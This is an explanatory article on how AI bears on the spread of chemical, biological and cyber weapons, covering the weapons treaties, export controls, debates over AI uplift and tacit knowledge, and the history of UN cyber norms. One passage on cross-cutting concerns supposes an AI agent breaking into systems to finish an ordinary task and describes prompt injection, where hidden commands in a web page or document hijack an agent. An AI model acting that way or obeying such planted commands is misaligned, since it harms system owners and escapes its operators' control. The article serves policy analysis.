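# AI and the spread of chemical, biological and cyber weapons in arms-control diplomacy

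## What proliferation means and what existing agreements cover

Governments and researchers increasingly treat some artificial intelligence (AI) systems as a proliferation problem. Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the means to make them, to states or groups that lacked them. With AI, the means are mostly know-how. A model that can guide its user through making a chemical or biological weapon, or through breaking into a computer system, could give many people an ability that used to take specialist training. Diplomats have discussed this risk at meetings of the two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, in United Nations talks on cyber security, at AI summits, and in talks between the United States and China. Nobody wrote the existing agreements with AI in mind, and much of the debate is about how far they already cover it.

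Nonproliferation is everything governments do to stop the spread of weapons, from export licences to police work. Arms control means agreements between states that limit, ban or increase transparency about certain weapons or their use. Disarmament means getting rid of existing weapons. In practice the terms overlap. A state that joins the chemical weapons treaty does some of each when it destroys its stocks, opens its factories to foreign inspectors and restricts what it sells abroad.

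Weapons can spread from one state to another or to non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government. A government that wants a weapon can usually find money, laboratories and trained staff, so the restraint on it is a treaty or fear of exposure and retaliation. Barry de Vries, a legal scholar at Giessen, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo showed interest in biological weapons. Terrorist groups do not sign treaties, but they have mostly lacked skill and materials, so a technology that supplies skill ought to matter more to them than to a large state.

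### The biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. In *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Filippa Lentzos counts 190 member states after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

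Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. Article I forbids any biological agent or toxin, however made, in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, a vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous virus, but only in the amounts its work requires. Because the treaty doesn't rely on a list of forbidden organisms, the ban also covers organisms that did not exist in 1972, including those designed on a computer, as soon as a state makes them for a hostile purpose.

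Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use because the negotiators did not want to duplicate the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Later review conferences agreed that Article I covers use as well. Article III forbids members to help anyone else acquire biological weapons. Article IV obliges each member to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its own territory, including those of individuals and companies. Under Article X, members also undertake to share equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. Nearly everything in biology is dual use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, so this commitment has been in tension with the prohibitions from the start.

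The BWC has no verification system to check whether members comply. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol through the 1990s, but the talks broke down in 2001 when the United States blocked it. Verification is difficult partly for technical reasons. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and compare the result with the records, but microbes multiply, and a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant.

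The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for any staff either. Member states created its Implementation Support Unit only in 2006, and the unit opened the next year with three people, according to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007). By 2023 it had four, and the whole convention ran on about $2.1 million a year. The convention also has no standing scientific body. Members were still negotiating one in August 2026, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026).

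Biological weapons did not become widespread in the half-century in which many commentators feared they would. Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for two decades, gives the BWC a major share of the credit, though the treaty is usually described as weak. He may be right, but the weapons were also hard to make and unpredictable to use. It is difficult to say how much of the restraint came from the treaty and how much from these obstacles, which matters a good deal if the obstacles are shrinking.

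### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, uses the same kind of purpose test as the BWC and adds the machinery that the BWC lacks. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them), unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

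The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that set out which chemicals states must report and inspectors may check. The ban is not limited to these lists, and a poison that appears on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone makes it to hurt people. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, explains that the drafters chose the scheduled chemicals by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 holds the classic warfare agents, which have few peaceful uses, and a state may possess no more than a tonne of them in total. Many Schedule 3 chemicals are ordinary industrial products that factories make in bulk.

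The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance. Each year states declare what their industry made, used and traded, and inspectors visit some of the sites. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 states had submitted declarations of their activities for the previous year, and six more had reported that they had nothing to declare (OPCW, 2026). For 2026 the OPCW budgeted about €82.9 million, roughly forty times the BWC's budget, and planned 210 industry inspections (OPCW, 2025). It also tracks trade in scheduled chemicals, and its staff train for investigations of alleged use and for "challenge" inspections, which one member can demand of another (OPCW, *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2026).

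In Britain, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero gathers information from about 350 organisations a year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Inspectors visited five times in 2025. Three visits were to plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, which become subject to checks above a threshold, generally 200 tonnes a year. The other two were to government facilities at Porton Down, the defence laboratory. This system is suited to large, state-run industrial weapons programmes. It is unlikely to find a few people in a rented workshop, a task that falls to national police and licensing authorities.

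Both treaties cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The BWC names them explicitly, and the CWC covers toxic chemicals regardless of origin. A newly designed toxin would therefore be illegal as a weapon under both treaties, though only the CWC has an inspectorate.

### Resolution 1540 and export controls

Both treaties bind only the states that join them. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which binds every state. The Council declared the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace, which allowed it to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and set binding rules, as a Chatham House briefing explains. Under the resolution, states must not support non-state actors who seek such weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid these actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use them, or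 to try to. States must also control related materials at home, with secure storage, border checks, export licences and penalties.

The resolution's term "related materials" includes technology as well as physical goods, provided that an item could help someone make or use such weapons and that "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or a state's own control list already cover it. "Technology" could include an AI model, but a model comes under the duty only once a treaty, an arrangement or a national list covers it, and the resolution leaves each government to write its own list. A committee of the Council receives reports on what states have done, but it has no inspectors.

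The "arrangements" are supplier regimes, informal groups of states that coordinate their export controls. The main one for chemical and biological weapons is the Australia Group. It has no charter, and its members meet each year in Paris to revise common lists and share intelligence on suspicious buyers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. Members are expected to refuse an export licence for a listed item when they fear it will end up in a weapons programme, but each government decides for itself. The lists have influence well beyond the membership, and *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) calls them de facto international standards. The Australia Group says they already cover technology and software as well as materials and equipment. A parallel body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use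 goods more broadly.

Many importing countries regard refused export licences as a breach of the promise in Article X of the BWC to share peaceful technology, while exporters insist that the decision is theirs alone. Guthrie lists this dispute among the hardest in the BWC talks. Any proposal to put AI models on a control list would raise the same dispute.

### Cyber operations

No treaty bans cyber weapons the way the BWC and CWC ban biological and chemical weapons. States may develop, buy and stockpile tools for breaking into computers, and many do. The UN General Assembly has endorsed a set of voluntary norms on cyber operations, and 72 states signed a UN convention against cybercrime when it opened for signature in October 2025. The convention covers crime and the sharing of evidence, but does not restrict governments' own arsenals.

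*Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, a New York research group that follows the UN Security Council, gives several reasons why cyber tools are hard to control. The tools are often cheap and open source, and they are not inherently civilian or military. Private companies own much of the network. An attacker can hide behind machines in other countries, and investigators who trace an operation to a particular device may still not learn who ordered it. A purpose test would also be hard to apply, since a security firm may probe a client's defences with the same program that a thief uses. Governments also have no agreement to give up hacking like the one they have against biological warfare.

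### The kinds of AI that matter

General-purpose models, the AI systems most people know, learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions, write and program. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make frontier models, the most capable at any given time. The company usually runs the model on its own computers, where the company can refuse requests and watch for abuse. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, including its safeguards. An AI agent, usually built on a general-purpose model, carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on the results. General-purpose models and agents are the main concern for cyber operations. For chemical and biological weapons, the question is uplift, meaning how much better someone performs a harmful task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as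 a search engine.

Biological design tools are more specialised. They are trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. They tend to help people who already know biology.

Some AI models are built for chemistry. Some of these predict a molecule's properties, including its toxicity, or propose new molecules with properties the user asks for. Others plan how to make a molecule by working backwards from it to simpler ingredients, which chemists call retrosynthesis. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of scientific advisers reports that companies sell these tools by subscription, that open-source versions run on a user's own machine, and that some vendors do little or nothing to check who their customers are.

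Automated laboratories connect the software to physical work. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The advisers cite a count of 15 organisations that offer this. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. The advisers list tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, among the barriers that have historically held back would-be makers of chemical weapons, along with access to ingredients and equipment. A robot that does the bench work could reduce the need for this skill, although such laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research settings.

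### Why the agreements fit AI awkwardly

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention ban weapons built with a chatbot's help just as they ban any others, because both bans depend on purpose, not on how the maker learned to build the weapon. But the AI model itself is not a toxic chemical, a precursor, a microbe or equipment specifically designed to disperse one. On a plain reading, neither a company that trains or publishes a model nor a state that allows it to do so breaks a rule in either treaty, unless the aim is to help someone get a weapon.

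Verification is the harder problem because it starts from physical things such as tonnes of chemicals, plants and shipments. The OPCW's advisers point out that a person who connected planning software to a remote laboratory could in principle have a complex molecule designed and made without handling any ingredients or equipment, and that monitoring purchases would then give only a partial picture. The schedules of controlled chemicals also have gaps. Thousands of chemical relatives of the known warfare agents fall outside current controls, and some may be as lethal, so the advisers want the OPCW to use AI to search for these gaps first. An AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so there is no stock to count, and nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them.

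The agreements also bind states, while private companies build most of the technology. Governments can regulate those companies through national law, and Article IV of the BWC and Resolution 1540 give them reasons to, but the outcome then depends heavily on the few countries where the leading developers are based. International bodies have little authority over this. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as its advisers acknowledge, and the BWC has no organisation that could receive one.

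Lentzos describes the present rules as largely designed for a different technological era. De Vries says new technology is making biological capability less dependent on state-run or highly specialised facilities, though he adds that some obstacles to a biological weapon remain. Anyone who wants a chemical or biological weapon must still make something physical, or get someone else to make it, so the old controls on ingredients, equipment and laboratories still have some effect. A cyberattack doesn't require this physical production because the know-how and the weapon are both software.

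## The range of concerns and the reasoning behind them

There is little overlap between the people who want to kill on a large scale and the scientists who could make a biological weapon. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to estimate the risks of frontier models, takes this observation from the writer Holden Karnofsky. AI could weaken this protection by giving would-be attackers the skills they lack. Most of the concerns below are versions of that worry, but some involve governments that already have skilled staff, or no human attacker at all.

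### Biology

General-purpose models can explain published methods, pull together scattered sources and suggest why an experiment failed. Most of this information is already on the internet, but novices can find and apply it faster with a model than with web searches alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some models can also advise users over live video as they work.

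Biological design tools could help someone create a new agent, or alter a known one to make it more harmful or harder to treat. Researchers have already used such a tool to generate a working virus, though it infects only bacteria. Many AI designs fail in the laboratory, so anyone using them must be able to test them. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written by Khotcholava (2026) for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), includes threats to agriculture and equipment as well as to people.

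An attacker also has to get a starting organism or its genetic material, supplies, and equipment. Suppliers and governments check some of these purchases, and a model might advise an attacker on how to evade the checks. Companies that make DNA to order are an obvious place to stop an attack, and many proposals would have them screen every order.

According to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, automated laboratories can shorten certain experiments from months to hours. The update warns that skills that used to act as barriers may spread as a result, though people still have to oversee the work.

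### Chemistry

Drug companies use software to predict which molecules are poisonous so that they can discard them. The same software can search for poisons, as researchers showed in a 2022 experiment. The OPCW's scientific advisers warn that someone could screen large numbers of molecules this way without doing any laboratory work that others might notice. Such a search could turn up poisons that the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules do not list.

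Synthesis-planning software can do work that used to take an experienced chemist, and it might find a route that avoids the ingredients governments monitor. The user still has to carry out the plan, deal with whatever goes wrong and make enough of the product.

A customer might instead pay a cloud laboratory or another provider to make it. The provider would then be best placed to catch misuse. The advisers suggest that providers verify their customers' identities, screen their requests and keep records.

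### Cyber operations

Most large programs contain flaws that could let an outsider in, and AI models have become very good at finding them. In the final of a US government competition, one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted. Defenders want this ability as much as attackers do, because they can repair the flaws they find.

AI can help attackers write code that exploits a software flaw, which shortens the time between the flaw's announcement and the first attacks. Organisations need that time to install the fix.

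A complete cyberattack involves choosing a target, getting in, moving through the network, and then stealing or destroying something. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known case of AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish, though one developer had reported an intrusion in which its model did 80–90% of the work. By April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts.

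Cyberattacks could also cause chemical or biological harm directly. An intruder who took over the controls of a chemical plant might release toxic gas without making a weapon. In a laboratory, an intruder might steal data on dangerous organisms or run experiments from someone else's account. Intruders can do more in laboratories that rely more on remote control.

### Concerns that cut across the fields

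States could use AI in their own weapons programmes. A government with money but few specialists might gain the most. There is little public evidence on this because governments classify it. AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them covers a state programme to develop a new biological agent.

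Thieves might steal the trained parameters of a model that a company runs itself. They could then remove its safeguards, as anyone already can with an open-weight model.

AI agents might carry out attacks that their owners did not intend. An agent could break into a system as a way to finish an ordinary task. An outsider could hijack it by hiding commands in a web page or document that it processes, which is known as prompt injection. Rules that depend on purpose are hard to apply to such attacks.

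Finally, AI makes it easier to fabricate evidence. Investigators of an alleged chemical attack rely on photographs, documents, witnesses and samples. Nico Dekens argues in *Evidence Poisoning*, an essay on open-source investigation, that an invented claim can look like several independent sources once people repost, translate and summarise it. The accused can also claim that real evidence is fake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, people dismissed documentation of war crimes as fabricated before examining it. The OPCW's advisers add that someone might trick an AI-based chemical detector into classifying a hazardous substance as harmless.

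Disputes over evidence are not new in this field. Lentzos and Bowsher argue in *CBRN disinformation as strategic weapon* that false stories about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons hide who is responsible and weaken trust in institutions and scientific expertise. Verification is especially vulnerable because an inspector's finding has little effect if governments can plausibly reject it.

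### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Policy documents often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, a 2023 US executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could make any of the four easier to develop. Some AI companies use the same grouping in their safety policies. The reasons for it are largely administrative. The same government offices and emergency services often handle all four, and Resolution 1540 covers nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones.

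A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large facilities to produce and which international inspectors track. A radiological weapon only scatters radioactive material, so it needs little design skill, but the attacker must get hold of a strong enough source. Advice from a chatbot does little to help anyone obtain these materials, so most of the debate about AI concerns chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

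### The chain of steps

Researchers usually picture an attack as a chain of steps. In a simple version, the attacker must intend to attack, learn how, get the materials, produce the weapon and deliver it. Failure at any step ends the attempt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that there has been no credible claim that AI models suggest previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. The concern is therefore that they make the existing steps easier.

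Estimates of how many steps in an attack an AI system could make easier are partly a matter of opinion. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps and concludes that ESM3, a protein design model, could make four of them easier, which it calls a subjective judgement. The paper leaves open how much easier each step would become, which matters more than the number of steps.

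An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an attempt has a 0.3 chance of getting through each of five steps, and success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243. Now suppose instead that one step is much harder than the rest, with a 0.01 chance of success.

| Invented case | Chances at the five steps | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
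|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, no AI | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Equal steps, AI doubles two | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 9.7 |
| One hard step, no AI | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| One hard step, AI doubles two others | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.01 | 0.32 |
| One hard step, AI eases only that step | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.81 |

Doubling the chance of success at each of two steps always makes overall success four times as likely. But if the hard step stays as hard as before, the odds only rise from about one in 12,000 to one in 3,100. Even if AI made two of the easier steps certain, only 0.9 in 1,000 attempts would succeed. A step with a 0.3 chance of success can improve by a factor of about three at most, while a step with a 0.01 chance can improve a hundredfold. So AI matters most where it eases the hardest step, and a model that gives excellent advice about easy steps may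 add little risk.

A group that is competent at one step is probably competent at the others, so the steps are probably not independent, as the calculation assumes. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled groups with a 0.75 chance of success at every step, and 900 from unskilled groups with a 0.25 chance. The average at each step is still 0.3, but the expected number of successes is about 25 instead of 2.4, and skilled groups account for nearly all of them. Relying on the average can therefore understate the danger by a factor of about ten.

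Attackers can also try again after a failure, or take another route. If a computer network has two independent ways in, each with a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.51. AI may also change how many people try. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. AI could raise any of the three, but the five-step example covers only the chance of success.

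Anterola and colleagues used this method to produce an illustrative estimate for cyber operations, but decided that the evidence on biology was too limited for a usable number. Most tests of AI models measure knowledge and planning, which belong to the early part of the chain. Researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps in the later stages, where a biological agent becomes a usable weapon.

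### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Scholars of past weapons programmes think that the hardest steps are the practical ones and that AI does little to ease them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, notes that since the 1980s people have expected each advance in biotechnology to put biological weapons within reach of amateurs. In her account, past programmes mostly had access to the technology they needed but struggled to build up tacit knowledge and to fit the separate parts of the work together.

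Her main example is a weapon that Soviet scientists designed at an institute in Russia and sent to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant had professional staff, a superpower's resources, samples and extensive written protocols, yet it needed five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. They also had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions, and the weapon they produced differed from the original.

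Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a protocol contains only what its writers could put into words. Some skills belong to one person, who may not be aware of having them, and others belong to a team and are lost when it breaks up. On this view, AI advice is another written protocol. It may contain serious errors that a beginner cannot recognise, and even perfect instructions don't give anyone practical skill. She also criticises assessments that stop at the design of an agent. Production, stabilisation, testing and dissemination each need different expertise, and both the American and Soviet programmes at times had contamination problems they could not solve.

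Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They think people can put most of the necessary skill into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training. They also list the practical elements that such a project needs, from getting materials to carrying out procedures, and report that three AI models from 2024 could explain them accurately. They add that existing tests overlook how much AI might help people who already have some skill.

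Unlike a printed protocol, an AI model can also answer follow-up questions and suggest why something went wrong, which is part of what the visiting Russian team did at Stepnogorsk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and one model did better than 94% of specialists on questions about laboratory problems in virology. As for manual skill, the OPCW's advisers cite research suggesting that AI and robots could "deskill" complex tasks, though somebody must still set up the equipment and notice when it fails.

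Neither side has proved its case. Brent and McKelvey checked whether the instructions were accurate, but not whether a beginner could follow them, and making explosives is a poor guide to working with living organisms. The Soviet example comes from a state that wanted large quantities of military weapons. A small group might settle for much less, though it would also have far fewer people and much less money.

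The objection seems strongest for complete beginners and weaker for scientists in neighbouring fields. These scientists already have laboratory skills and mainly lack specialist knowledge, which a model can supply most easily. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI as a possible bridge for them. They are far fewer than beginners, but in the example with skilled and unskilled groups, the skilled minority accounted for almost all the successes.

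### How well the idea of proliferation fits

Chemical, biological and cyber weapons differ in ways that affect how far governments can treat AI as a proliferation problem.

| | Chemical | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for materials | High: more harm generally takes more chemicals | Small amounts can be enough to start, but they need skilled handling | An ordinary computer and a connection |
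| Speed of copying | Plans copy instantly, but each batch takes work | Designs copy instantly, and living agents can multiply | Tools copy instantly and work at once |
| Ease of defence | Protective equipment and treatment help, if they arrive in time | Detection and vaccines help, but can take months | Repairs can spread worldwide in hours, but many users install them late |
| Ease of attribution | Samples can help, though states dispute the findings | Hard: an attack can resemble a natural outbreak | Hard: attackers can work through others or imitate them |

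The comparison with proliferation fits chemical and biological weapons best. A few developers make the most capable models, much as a few suppliers make certain sensitive equipment, so controls on those developers can slow the spread. If those controls fail, the older checks on materials and laboratories might still stop an attack, whereas cyber operations rarely face a second check of this kind.

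Dangerous cyber tools had also reached non-state actors well before AI became capable. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, a UNIDIR study (Mraz, 2026), describes a criminal market that sells or rents attack tools to people who could not build them. AI adds to that market, so a policy that aims only to keep cyber capabilities from new actors starts too late. The more realistic aims are to limit how powerful the tools become and to help defenders keep up.

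The comparison between the spread of AI and the spread of weapons is weakest on defence. Nobody is safer when more countries acquire nerve agents, but when more companies acquire a model that finds software flaws, many of them can repair their systems before an attacker gets in. However, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and hospitals or small firms may be slow to install repairs.

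In an illustrative estimate, Anterola and colleagues put the extra damage from public access to a model that can carry out a full network attack at about $68 billion a year, assuming that AI gave defenders no help. Roughly 73% of that damage came from common crimes such as phishing and ordinary malware. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the damage from these crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The inputs are largely the team's own assumptions, so the totals are rough, but defenders' access to the same models could clearly prevent a large share of the harm. In biology, AI may speed up vaccine development and outbreak detection, but people must still make the vaccine and give it to patients.

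Attribution affects whether threats of punishment work, because a government that expects to be identified has a reason to hold back. Mraz reports that some state-backed groups now use criminal tools, and even criminals, which makes it harder to tell a government's operation from an ordinary crime. Attackers can also plant clues that point to another country, so a government might retaliate against a state that had nothing to do with the attack. This danger is less common with theft or fraud.

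## How software and science entered arms control, 1998 to 2021

Diplomats at first discussed hacking and weapons science in separate meetings, and for years AI hardly came up in either. Russia brought cyber security to the UN General Assembly by introducing a resolution. The Assembly adopted it in December 1998, without a vote according to a United Nations fact sheet. In the text, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), the Assembly expressed concern that information technology could harm international stability and asked governments whether the world needed principles to make information systems more secure.

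Citizen Lab (2012), a research group at the University of Toronto, pointed out that the resolution came through the Assembly's First Committee, which also handles nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution itself does not use the word "weapon". According to *UN Norms*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, the choice of committee still hampers the talks. Cybercrime belongs to a different UN office, and the committee has no mandate over espionage.

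### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

Russia followed up in 1999 with a set of principles on information security, which won little support, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The UN then turned to Groups of Governmental Experts. Governments nominate the 15 to 25 members of each group, who meet in private and issue a report only if they all agree.

The first group met in 2004 and 2005 under a Russian chairman, Andrey Krutskikh, and could not agree on a report. Its members disagreed about the military uses of information technology and about whether the talks should cover content that crosses borders. According to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, the United States objected that the proposals would let governments approve or ban information entering their territory. Another Russian resolution passed in 2005 by 163 votes to one, with the United States against.

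American opposition ended in 2009, and the next groups did better. A 2010 report set out a short programme of work, and in 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies to cyberspace. In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which they set out in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). States should:

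- cooperate to make the use of information technology more stable and secure;
- consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible;
- not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- exchange information and help each other prosecute terrorists and criminals;
- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
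- not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, in breach of international law;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond to requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- keep supply chains secure, and seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools and techniques;
- encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share the remedies;
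- not harm other states' computer emergency teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

Most of these norms concern cooperation and good practice. Only three are mainly about restraint by states, and the one on infrastructure bars only acts that already violate international law. The experts added that the norms do not limit otherwise lawful actions, and none of the norms mentions spying.

The norm on supply chains brought the language of proliferation into the cyber talks. But the experts did not define a malicious tool or draw up a list like the chemical treaty's schedules, so each government decides which tools it should stop from spreading.

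The General Assembly called on all UN members to follow the norms. But the next group failed in 2017 because its members disagreed about self-defence, countermeasures (steps a state may take against another that has wronged it) and how international law applies. Russia and China feared that the United States would use agreed language on these points to justify retaliation, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. The Cuban expert said the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, according to *Back to Square One?* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

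After that, the United States sponsored another UN expert group, while Russia sponsored a parallel UN working group open to every member state. Both reached consensus in 2021. The experts, now from 25 states, used the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) to explain how governments might carry out each norm. To stop malicious tools from spreading, governments could require vendors to design their products securely and ban hidden "backdoors". They could also restrict the trade in undisclosed software flaws and legally protect researchers who look for them.

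The 2021 group warned that an attack launched from a country's territory may not be enough to show that its government was responsible, and that accusations need evidence. As a compromise, the group also noted that states might one day negotiate further binding obligations, without committing them to a treaty.

Paul Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss group ICT4Peace, writes in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that states have often broken the norms. His example is the apparently widespread practice of planting malicious software in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. In 2025, states agreed to create a permanent UN forum, which now oversees the norms but has no means of verifying compliance either.

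### Why states did not agree to ban cyber weapons

Russia has wanted a binding treaty from the start. According to RUSI, Russia hoped to restrain American military use of a technology in which Russia was far behind. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, makes the same argument and adds that Moscow would probably not have complied with the treaty. These are Western readings of Russian motives, but they help explain why the proposal drew so much suspicion.

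States that favour a treaty also argue that existing law has gaps, or that cyberspace is too unusual for governments simply to apply the old rules to it, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Most countries disagree. The United States and its allies hold that international law already binds states in cyberspace, as World Politics Review explains, and some opponents fear that a new treaty would cast doubt on existing law.

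The Western position also benefits states with strong cyber forces. Existing law restricts the use of force but leaves room for a great deal of hacking that falls short of it. RUSI notes that some Western governments were not unhappy with the deadlock, because it left them free to act, and that no major power is willing to give up offensive cyber operations.

Cyber arms control also faces practical obstacles. Borghard and Lonergan, two researchers at the US Army's cyber institute, point out in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018) that nobody can count cyber weapons the way they count warheads, because their makers can keep producing more. Some tools also work against only one target, so a count would be a poor measure of a country's strength. Techniques also change so fast that a treaty could be out of date before it took effect.

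Inspection would be harder still, because malicious software can come from almost any computer. Inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and what they learned would help them attack those networks. States could instead check on each other by spying, as they did with satellites in the Cold War, but they would have to break into networks rather than just take pictures, and the target could not tell whether an intruder was checking compliance or preparing an attack. A state that caught another cheating would still have to convince the other parties, possibly long after the event.

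An essay in The New Atlantis (2011) argued that verifying a cyber ban would make the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) look simple. But the BWC exists without any verification, so a lack of inspectors cannot be the only reason there is no cyber treaty. Governments would also have more to give up, because they use hacking every day for spying. However, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the BWC, which is a fair reason to distrust bans that nobody can check.

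A Wilson Center paper argues that the United States should negotiate some limits with Russia, because Cold War missile and troop treaties improved security and gave rivals a regular way to talk, even though some have since lapsed. Borghard and Lonergan also see a use for smaller steps, such as measures that build confidence between rivals. Such measures often relied on giving notice of military activity during the Cold War, but RUSI points out that cyber operations depend on secrecy. RUSI also thinks governments lack the fear that drove nuclear talks after the Cuban missile crisis, because no cyberattack threatens a country's existence.

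### The attempt to control intrusion software

While the UN talks dealt with how states behave, some governments tried to control the tools. During the Arab uprisings that began in 2010, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western companies' software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add two kinds of surveillance technology to its list of dual-use goods (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The first was equipment for monitoring internet traffic, and the second, which caused most of the trouble, was a set of items connected with "intrusion software".

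Governments had controlled code before 2013. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which protects data, as a munition, and the FBI spent three years investigating the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the export of his encryption program. The 2013 decision was the first large international attempt to stop the spread of software for breaking into computers.

The Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside.

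The list covered equipment and software for generating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing intrusion software. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* explains that the aim was to control the systems used to deliver it. The members did not control intrusion software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of it.

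Security researchers said that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software described ordinary programming. The main complaint of Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* was that it confused a technique with one of its uses. Antivirus programs, remote management tools and operating systems all change how other programs run. One early Windows firewall installed itself this way, and a popular Microsoft programming library is designed to make such changes, often to repair software while it is running.

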